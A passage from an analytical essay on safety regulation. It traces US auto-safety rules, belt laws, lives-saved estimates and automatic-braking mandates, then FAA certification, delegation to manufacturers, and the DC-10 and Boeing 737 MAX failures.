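This episode suggests that getting a rule adopted is not always the hard part. The interlock worked, it was affordable, a rule required it, and nearly all new cars had it, but voters got rid of it in just over a year.

The passive-restraint rule lasted longer, but for most of that time it had not taken effect. NHTSA first proposed one in 1969. In 1972 it required passive restraints in cars built after August 1975, then postponed the deadline. In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, shelved the requirement in favour of a voluntary trial because he feared another public revolt. His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it in 1977 for models from 1982 to 1984. Manufacturers could comply with either air bags or automatic belts, which wrapped around the occupant when the door closed. In October 1981, under President Reagan, the agency rescinded the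 rule. It reasoned that manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of their cars, and that owners could easily detach most of those belts. The rule might therefore, in its view, cost a billion dollars a year without saving many lives.

State Farm and other insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring air bags without the option of automatic belts. Five of the nine justices also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The Court held that an agency must give good reasons for withdrawing a rule, much as it must for making one, but it didn't order anyone to install air bags. Because of that holding, the decision is still a leading precedent in American administrative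 law. Justice White counted about 60 official notices on this standard and wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

Elizabeth Dole, who became Secretary of Transportation in 1983, settled the matter with a bargain in July 1984. Manufacturers had to put passive restraints in 10 percent of their 1987 models, rising to all of their 1990 models. But the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed adequate laws requiring people to wear seat belts by April 1989. Manufacturers therefore had a strong reason to want belt laws, and they paid for a campaign to get them. New York enacted the first that same month, and many other states followed. Several of the laws were too weak to meet Dole's conditions, so the passive restraint requirement stayed in force alongside them. In December 1991 Congress went further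 and required air bags for both front seats in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

It had taken 28 years from the first proposal, but the opponents were right about some things. In 1977 the government expected passive restraints to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Kahane credits frontal air bags with saving 2,930 lives in 2012, compared with 15,485 for seat belts. Air bags fell short partly because so many people wore belts by then, which left fewer deaths for air bags to prevent, but the forecast also seems to have overestimated how well an air bag protects someone without a belt. Early air bags inflated hard enough to kill small people sitting close to them. Between 1990 and 2008 they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children, before redesigned versions replaced most of the dangerous ones. Putting the 1975 designs into every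 car would probably have revealed this problem sooner but killed more people. I still think the delay was mostly institutional, since hardly anyone was using the time to find and fix the problem.

### From rules to recalls

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the lawyers Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst explain how fights like this pushed NHTSA away from the job Congress had created it to do, which was to write rules that would make every new car safer. By the mid-1970s the agency was putting more of its effort into recalls, in which a manufacturer has to repair a defect in cars it has already sold.

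On their account, the courts did much to cause this. Manufacturers could challenge any new standard before it took effect, and judges examined the agency's evidence closely. In 1972 a federal court held up the passive-restraint rule because NHTSA had not specified its crash-test dummy objectively enough, and in 1978 another threw out key parts of a braking standard for heavy trucks. Recalls fared much better in court because the agency mainly had to show that a significant number of parts had failed, and judges were used to disputes over faulty products. Congress signaled the same preference for recalls in 1974, with a law that banned the interlock and required manufacturers to repair recalled cars for free.

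Mashaw and Harfst think the change left the public worse off, because defects cause only a small share of crashes and a recall doesn't improve the design of other cars. Their explanation is persuasive for the 1970s and 1980s, though the courts also saved the passive-restraint rule in 1983. It fits later decades less well. NHTSA had little trouble requiring electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, in all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year, but many manufacturers were already fitting it.

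### What the belt laws did

The Australian state of Victoria began requiring people to wear seat belts in 1970, 14 years before New York did. In the meantime, more and more American cars had belts, but few people used them. Kahane estimates that all vehicle safety technology together saved between 4,000 and 4,600 lives a year from 1978 to 1983, with no lasting growth, because belt use was falling as the equipment improved. The number saved each year then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. That increase was too fast to have come from new cars replacing old ones. State laws had persuaded millions of people to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

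A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

deaths = D × (1 − e × u)

D is the number of people who would die if nobody wore a belt, e is the fraction of those deaths that wearing a belt prevents, and u is the fraction of people who wear one. NHTSA usually sets e at 0.45 for the front seats of cars. Observers found about 14 percent of people wearing belts in 1984 and about 90 percent in 2016.

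If D is the number of deaths when no one wears a seat belt, then deaths at 14 percent belt use are D × (1 − 0.45 × 0.14), or 0.937D. At 90 percent they are D × (1 − 0.45 × 0.90), or 0.595D. The increase in belt use reduces deaths by a little over 36 percent, with no new technology.

The formula assumes that D stays the same, so that people drive as far and as carefully with belts as without them, and that a belt is equally effective for everyone. It also assumes that people who have serious crashes wear belts as often as everyone else, which is not quite true, because drunk and reckless drivers are less likely to buckle up. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that belts saved 13,941 people and would have saved another 2,804 if everyone in a fatal crash had worn one. Dividing 13,941 by the sum of the two gives a u of about 0.83, several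 points below the rate roadside observers counted. With 0.83 in place of 0.90, the fall in deaths is about a third, though the figure for 1984 would need a similar correction.

NHTSA is still trying to get more people to wear seat belts. Congress lifted the old limit on buzzers in 2012, and in early 2025 the agency finalised a rule on louder and longer reminders. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's survey, manufacturers had until September 2026 to comply for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats, but they petitioned for more time and NHTSA eased the requirements.

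### Counting the lives saved

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. He could not get this figure from the trend in deaths alone, because the roads were becoming safer anyway. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* reports that deaths per kilometre driven fell 94 percent between 1921 and 2002, and much of that fall came before there were any federal standards.

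Instead he combined NHTSA's separate studies of each device, most of which compared cars built just before and just after a model received it. His example starts with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology and no belts. Steering columns that collapse on impact prevent 12.1 percent of those deaths, leaving 879. Three-point belts prevent 42 percent of the remaining deaths, leaving 510. Air bags prevent 25.3 percent of those, so 381 drivers die and 619 survive.

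Kahane's actual calculation works backwards from recorded deaths. If 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in cars with all of this equipment, he infers that 1,000 would have died without it. He does this for each type of crash, seat and vehicle in the national database of fatal crashes, and adds up the results. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reproduces a breakdown in which seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, over half the total, and improved steering columns for 79,989.

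The total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily or ahead of a rule, so it isn't the number of lives that regulation saved, though people sometimes quote it that way. The share credited to each device depends partly on the order in which Kahane removes the devices, but the total doesn't. The estimate also comes from the agency that wrote the standards, though the methods are open to inspection.

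Vehicle technology was about half the story. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012. Kahane attributes a 56 percent reduction in risk to the vehicles and their belts, and a further 57 percent reduction to everything else, including better roads, faster ambulances, less drunk driving and an older population. (The two multiply: 0.44 × 0.43 is about 0.19.)

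### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the first federal standards had saved no lives on balance. He reasoned that people accept a certain amount of risk in exchange for getting somewhere quickly, so if a crash becomes less dangerous, they will drive faster or pay less attention. Economists now call this kind of response the Peltzman effect. Peltzman modelled death rates from before the standards, using factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers, and projected them to 1972. Total deaths roughly matched the projection, but fewer occupants and more pedestrians had died than expected.

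Kahane's method cannot detect whether belted drivers become more careless. If they crash more often, each extra death raises his estimate of lives saved. National totals from the late 1980s give Peltzman a little apparent support, but they can't separate careless driving from other explanations. Between 1984 and 1988, as belt use soared, occupant deaths rose from 30,177 to 34,245. Americans drove about 18 percent more miles, so deaths per mile fell by around 4 percent, but Kahane's figures imply a fall of about 13 percent. The economy was growing strongly, which usually brings more dangerous driving, and from 1987 many states raised their speed limits. Some people also began falsely telling the police that they had been wearing a belt, which inflates the estimate of lives saved.

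Comparing states works better, because they passed their belt laws in different years. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav did this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They found that higher belt use reduced total deaths, but by considerably less than NHTSA's estimates implied. They found no significant evidence that it made driving more careless.

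A full offset is also hard to reconcile with the long-run trend. If safer vehicles had saved nobody, the other factors would have to explain the entire fall in deaths per mile since 1983, about 57 percent on Kahane's figures. Some offset is plausible for devices that drivers can feel working. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. Drivers don't feel a seat belt working until they crash, which may be why an offset is so hard to find for belts.

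### Similar cars, different countries

In a 2014 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Leonard Evans, a physicist who had spent three decades at General Motors, compared road deaths in the United States with those in 25 other countries. All of these countries could buy much the same vehicles, so a large difference in results should reflect something other than technology. American road deaths peaked at 54,589 in 1972 and had fallen by 41 percent by 2011, while Dutch road deaths fell by about 80 percent. If the United States had matched the Dutch decline, more than 20,000 fewer Americans would have died in 2011.

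The comparison somewhat overstates the Dutch advantage because it counts total deaths, and the American population grew much faster. Deaths per person fell by about 60 percent in the United States and 84 percent in the Netherlands, which is still a wide gap. Evans blamed American policy for concentrating on vehicles and their manufacturers' faults while other countries did more about speeding and drunk driving. That conclusion suited his former employer, but the belt laws support at least part of it, since the largest jump in lives saved came from getting people to wear the belts already in their cars.

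The gap has since widened. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, an analysis by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that American road deaths per 100,000 people rose by 22.5 percent between 2013 and 2022, from 10.41 to 12.76. In 27 other high-income countries, the median change was a 19.4 percent fall. The American pedestrian death rate rose by 50 percent. These figures do not isolate the effect of any single policy. Americans drive more, in heavier vehicles and on roads built for higher speeds, and some of those differences would persist under any traffic law.

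### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking spread first through a voluntary commitment by carmakers. In 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, persuaded 20 manufacturers to promise to put it in at least 95 percent of their new vehicles. The manufacturers had done so for lighter vehicles by the end of 2023. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for heavier pickups and vans too.

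The promise set a low standard. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. Many systems do much better, but the president of IIHS told Carrier Management (2024) that its research found systems meant to protect pedestrians often performed poorly in the dark.

Congress had ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, brake automatically at up to 90, and detect pedestrians by day and night. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million a year. That is just under a million dollars for each death prevented, without counting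 the injuries prevented.

The manufacturers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, got only small changes, and sued in January 2025. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story in French, the Alliance called the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

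On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The change is not final, though the headline of the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests it is. NHTSA still has to take 60 days of public comment and issue a rule, so for now the 2029 deadline stands and the lawsuit is pending. NHTSA says it wants the delay because 2025 models performed poorly at high speed and in poor light in preliminary tests. It has also asked for evidence on cars that brake when nothing is there. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and found it strange that the same department was hurrying to approve driverless cars that rely on automatic braking.

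If NHTSA's estimate is right, and manufacturers could have met the original date but now wait for the later one, crashes involving two years' worth of new cars will eventually cause about 700 deaths that the standard would have prevented. If they couldn't have met it, the fix did not yet exist in the form the rule requires, and the delay will lead to far fewer preventable deaths. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because the manufacturers know most about what their systems can do and have a reason to be pessimistic. They also certify their own cars, and no American official approves a design before it goes on sale.

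## Who certifies the aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before anyone can sell the aircraft in the United States. Certification is formal approval, before use, that a design meets a stated safety standard. The FAA depends on manufacturers' own employees for much of this work, and manufacturers know far more about their aircraft than any official does. This makes the system less clearly an improvement on the one for cars, whose makers certify themselves.

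### From a drawing to a passenger flight

A new aircraft design needs three approvals before it can carry passengers. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's ability to build that design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft.

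Getting a type certificate takes years. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA decides which rules the design has to satisfy, normally those in force on the date of the application. They then agree how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. The manufacturer produces the evidence, and FAA engineers, or company employees acting for the FAA, decide whether it is good enough. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate.

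A new version of an old aircraft needs only an amended certificate. The manufacturer is supposed to bring the parts it changes up to current rules, but the FAA can make exceptions where that would be impractical. The Boeing 737 MAX, approved in March 2017, was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), the FAA let Boeing leave out a system that helps pilots prioritise simultaneous warnings. Such systems had been common on newly certified types since 1982, but Boeing argued that adding one to the 737 would be impractical and expensive.

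### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers list the ways each system on the aircraft could fail and rate each failure by its effect. Failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew near the limit of what it can handle | 1 in 10 million | B |
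| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The billion-hour target comes from rough arithmetic. Regulators started from an accident record in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. A new design should therefore have no more than one serious accident caused by system failure per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and divided the total equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

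No manufacturer can test directly whether a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. If a failure happens at a rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is about e^(−pn). To be 95 percent confident that p is below one in a billion, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

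Instead, engineers argue for the figure from the reliability of the parts, which they can test. Suppose two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. The chance of that is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But this result depends heavily on the channels being independent. If just 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. Certification engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes. Under a separate design principle, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it seems.

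This method doesn't work for software, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate and two copies with the same bug will fail together. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody could measure failure rates this low for software, even by running several independently written versions side by side.

The industry's answer is DO-178, first published in 1982, a standard for developing airborne software. It prescribes how carefully people must work for each hazard class. The current edition sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. At level A, developers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and someone other than the author has to verify much of the work. These checks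 give good grounds for confidence in the software, but they don't measure its failure rate.

Levy and Perl (2026) propose a similar kind of certification for AI models in *Bounding the Black Box*. They claim that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This may be true, but only if "failure" means that the software did not meet its requirements. Developers who follow DO-178 show that their software does what its requirements specify, so if the requirements are dangerous, the software will be too. This is roughly what happened with the 737 MAX.

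### Why the FAA delegates

Delegation means that a regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff do part of the certification. The main argument for it is that the government could not do the work alone. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, compared with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing, according to View from the Wing. Most of Boeing's engineers don't work on certification, so the ratio is somewhat misleading, but the FAA does have less expertise. The people who designed a new wing or flight computer usually understand it best, and the FAA can't easily hire and keep specialists in every such field. Officials who signed everything themselves would also spend most of the day on routine checks.

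For decades the FAA picked individual company engineers to act for it and dealt with them directly. In 2005 it introduced Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a unit inside the company and the company manages the people in it. At Boeing these people are called authorised representatives. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and makes decisions about their careers.

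Authorised representatives may go easy on their employer. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A less obvious risk is that if a regulator hands over enough of the work, its own staff may stop understanding the product well enough to notice what the company hasn't told them.

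### The DC-10 cargo door

The FAA certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outward, so the pressure inside the aircraft pushed it open instead of holding it shut. An electric motor turned hooks around fittings on the door frame, and a worker then pulled down a handle that slid pins into place behind the hooks. If the hooks had not turned all the way, the pins were supposed to jam and stop the handle from closing. But the linkage bent, and a strong baggage handler could force the handle down anyway, which also turned off the warning light in the cockpit.

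The cables that controlled the tail ran along the cabin floor. If the cargo door came off in flight, air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above was still pressurised, and the floor collapsed onto the cables. The same collapse could disable the backup controls. McDonnell Douglas had seen this happen in a ground pressure test in May 1970, when a cargo door blew open and part of the cabin floor gave way. The company modified the door but not the floor.

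On 12 June 1972, the rear door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open over Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly collapsed and damaged the controls, but the crew steered with the engines and landed at Detroit, and all 67 people on board survived. The aircraft was intact enough for investigators to see within days what had gone wrong.

The FAA's regional office drafted an airworthiness directive, a binding order to fix the door, but the agency never issued it. FAA head John Shaffer and Jackson McGowen, president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division, agreed by telephone that the company would deal with the problem itself, through service bulletins advising airlines to make changes. This became known as the gentleman's agreement. Accident investigators then recommended a lock that nobody could force and vents to protect the floor, but the FAA ordered neither.

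Dan Applegate was in charge of product engineering for the DC-10 at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage. On 27 June he warned his managers in a memo that cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next twenty years, and that he expected this to usually destroy the aircraft. His superior didn't seriously dispute the engineering, but worried that Convair might have to pay for the changes if it raised the matter. Convair's management decided not to pursue it, and the memo reached neither McDonnell Douglas nor the FAA.

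On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door minutes after leaving Paris for London. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the forest of Ermenonville, killing all 346 people on board. McDonnell Douglas's workers had not fitted the support plate that one of the bulletins recommended for the door mechanism, although the company's records showed that they had fitted it before delivery. A small window let ground staff check the position of the locking pins, but nobody looked through it before the flight.

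A binding order would probably have helped, because airlines have to record that they have complied with a directive, and someone might have inspected the door. But it might not have saved the aircraft, as people often claim, because the factory's records already listed work as done that nobody had done, and an order would not by itself have exposed that. The stronger criticism is that the bulletins called for only a modest repair and left the floor as it was. Engineers could have redesigned the lock and protected the floor in 1972, but the FAA ordered a new lock only after the Paris crash, and it did not require airlines to protect the floors of wide-body aircraft against a sudden loss of pressure until 1975.

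### How MCAS came to depend on one sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to place them differently on the wing. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the angle was too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The original pilot manuals didn't mention MCAS.

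The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up with their electric switches, MCAS reset and could push it down again five seconds later.

As first designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and it worked only at high speed. In March 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This made a false reading just after takeoff much more dangerous, but Boeing didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told the committee that at the time he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

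This design passed because Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" only in an extreme manoeuvre. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out dependence on a single sensor. Boeing gave the lower rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, and FAA guidance assumed that they would respond within about four seconds. In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

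A rough calculation shows how much depended on that assumption. The limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have up to 144 such failures annually and still meet the target. If crews failed to recover from one in 100 of them, the fleet would lose more than one aircraft a year. So a design can meet every numerical limit and still be unacceptably dangerous if someone has put a failure in the wrong class.

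### What Boeing told the FAA

The FAA might have caught the error if it had known more. The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, relied heavily on Boeing's emails and presentations. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test flight, one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues discounted those concerns. At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

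Boeing had a strong reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

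In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators and NASA staff, reviewed the certification and blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA couldn't have assessed MCAS properly because it had limited involvement and too little awareness of how the system worked. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the panel found the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design. Boeing's representatives didn't disclose important information, but delegation also carried the less obvious risk that the FAA would be poorly placed to ask for it.

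After the first crash, Boeing reviewed its own conduct and told the FAA that it had not violated any process. A draft FAA review in early 2019 found no breaches either. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice. In January 2021, in an agreement with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

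### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but didn't mention the stabiliser or the switches that cut its power. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, without the off-duty pilot. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

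The Indonesian investigators' final report listed many contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the mistaken assumptions about pilots, as well as a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records. Both pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed, though some people blamed the airline and its crew.

In early November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. It had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. On 3 December its staff completed a risk analysis. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly, but still projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths across a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

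That decision looks indefensible in hindsight, but the FAA's projection makes it easier to understand. Fifteen crashes in 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service, so the same rate implies only about a 2 percent chance of another crash before July, assuming that the risk is the same in every year of an aircraft's life. The projection is often quoted as though the FAA had accepted 15 crashes, but an official could have thought that the risk was tolerable for seven months and not permanently.

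The mistake was assuming that only 1 in 100 crews would fail. Two crews were known to have faced the fault by then. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. Two cases are a tiny sample, but neither they nor Boeing's own simulator test supported a 99 percent success rate. If half of all crews would fail, the expected number of crashes before July was 50 times higher, a little over one.

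On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. A sensor had failed, and MCAS activated four times during the flight. This crew did cut the power to the stabiliser, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

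Repairing MCAS was not technically difficult. The redesigned software compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Boeing had already used two sensors for a version of MCAS on a military tanker. By the definitions used for boilers and the Comet, this hazard was technically solvable before the MAX carried passengers.

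### The 2020 Act and the missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act kept delegation but tried to repair it:

- Manufacturers have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can act without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA has to approve the individuals who act for it inside a company, and can penalise managers who interfere with them.
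- The FAA can't delegate findings about new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

These provisions closely match the failures of the MAX, but it's harder to tell how much they have changed in practice. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference with its authorised representatives less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The Act also gave manufacturers two years before every new airliner had to have the modern warning system that the 737 lacked. When Boeing was about to miss that deadline for two further versions of the MAX, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

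On 5 January 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, kept no record, and closed it without the bolts. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX* (2026).

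The FAA (2026) states that it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which declare new aircraft safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Both decisions came before the blowout, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) suggests that the FAA took this power away in response to it. Government inspectors were therefore signing the final certificates when the aircraft with missing bolts left the factory. They couldn't see behind the cabin wall any better than Boeing's staff could, and they had no record indicating that they should look there.

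The FAA has since given this authority back in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing certificates for some aircraft, switching each week. Over eight months, inspections produced similar results whichever of them was issuing the certificates, and the FAA then let Boeing resume issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. In May 2025 it had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years. Boeing still can't approve the design of a new model by itself. The FAA says its inspectors will spend more time on earlier stages of production.

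The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and a better one than the FAA's previous attempt. View from the Wing reports that when the FAA tried to restore Boeing's authority in 2023, the transport department's inspector general found that the agency had no objective criteria and had relied on just three inspections for the 787. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing their weeks with its own, so the result may not hold once the comparison ends. The test also covered only whether factories build aircraft to the approved design, not whether Boeing would now disclose a problem like MCAS while the FAA was still approving the design.

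### When delegation has worked

Defenders of delegation can cite a strong safety record. Company engineers acting for the FAA helped certify almost every American airliner now flying. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a scheduled American airliner killed more than one passenger. The collision that ended this run, between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, had no obvious connection to how the FAA certified the airliner. In January 2020, a committee that the transport department appointed after the MAX crashes concluded that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a useful part of it.

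The record shows that delegation is compatible with very high levels of safety, so it is not bound to fail. Whether delegation caused that safety can't be determined from the record, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation have also improved. There is also no comparison case, since every country that certifies large airliners relies heavily on manufacturers.

Delegation explains only part of these failures. The FAA knew about the DC-10's faulty door and had drafted an order, but its head chose an informal promise instead. By the time the door plug failed, the FAA had already taken back the final sign-off. Only the MAX is clearly a failure of delegation, and even there the FAA kept the aircraft flying after learning what MCAS did. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on the 787's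 lightning protection. It attributed the agency's weak oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. If that is right, replacing Boeing's representatives with government engineers would not have been enough, because managers could have overruled them too.

The kind of judgement that the FAA delegates seems to matter more. Most certification work is checking a familiar part against a settled rule. Competent engineers usually agree on the answer, and a false one is easy to expose later, so a company employee can do this about as well as an official. But MCAS was new, Boeing changed it late, and its safety depended on a guess about how startled pilots would behave. There was no settled rule to check it against, and Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if the guess was pessimistic. An outsider's opinion was most valuable on this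 kind of question, which the FAA was also least equipped to judge.

Outcomes also depend on whether the person who sees the danger can reach someone with the power and the will to act. Applegate's warning stopped at his company's management. Boeing's representatives raised their concerns with colleagues who had a schedule to keep. The FAA's analysts did reach a review board, but the main assumption in their projection was wrong.

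These conclusions come from disasters and one narrow escape, which are a biased sample. Boeing's employees probably raised similar worries about aircraft that never crashed, and some must have been mistaken. Nobody has counted how often a delegated engineer objected, the company listened, and the aircraft was safer as a result. Without that count, these cases can show where delegation is weakest but not how often it fails.

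## Safety recommendations that were not adopted

Boeing's representatives mostly raised their concerns about MCAS inside the company, but accident investigators publish theirs. After a serious transport accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports what caused it and recommends changes to prevent another. If the main obstacle to safety were ignorance of the fix, a public recommendation from a respected official body should be enough to get it adopted. These are rough dates for four devices that the NTSB recommended.

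| | NTSB first asked | Legal requirement | Deadline for installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning | Early 1970s | 1974 | 1975 |
| Airborne collision avoidance (TCAS) | About 1970 | 1987 | 1993, originally 1991 |
| Positive train control | 1970 | 2008 | 2020, originally 2015 |
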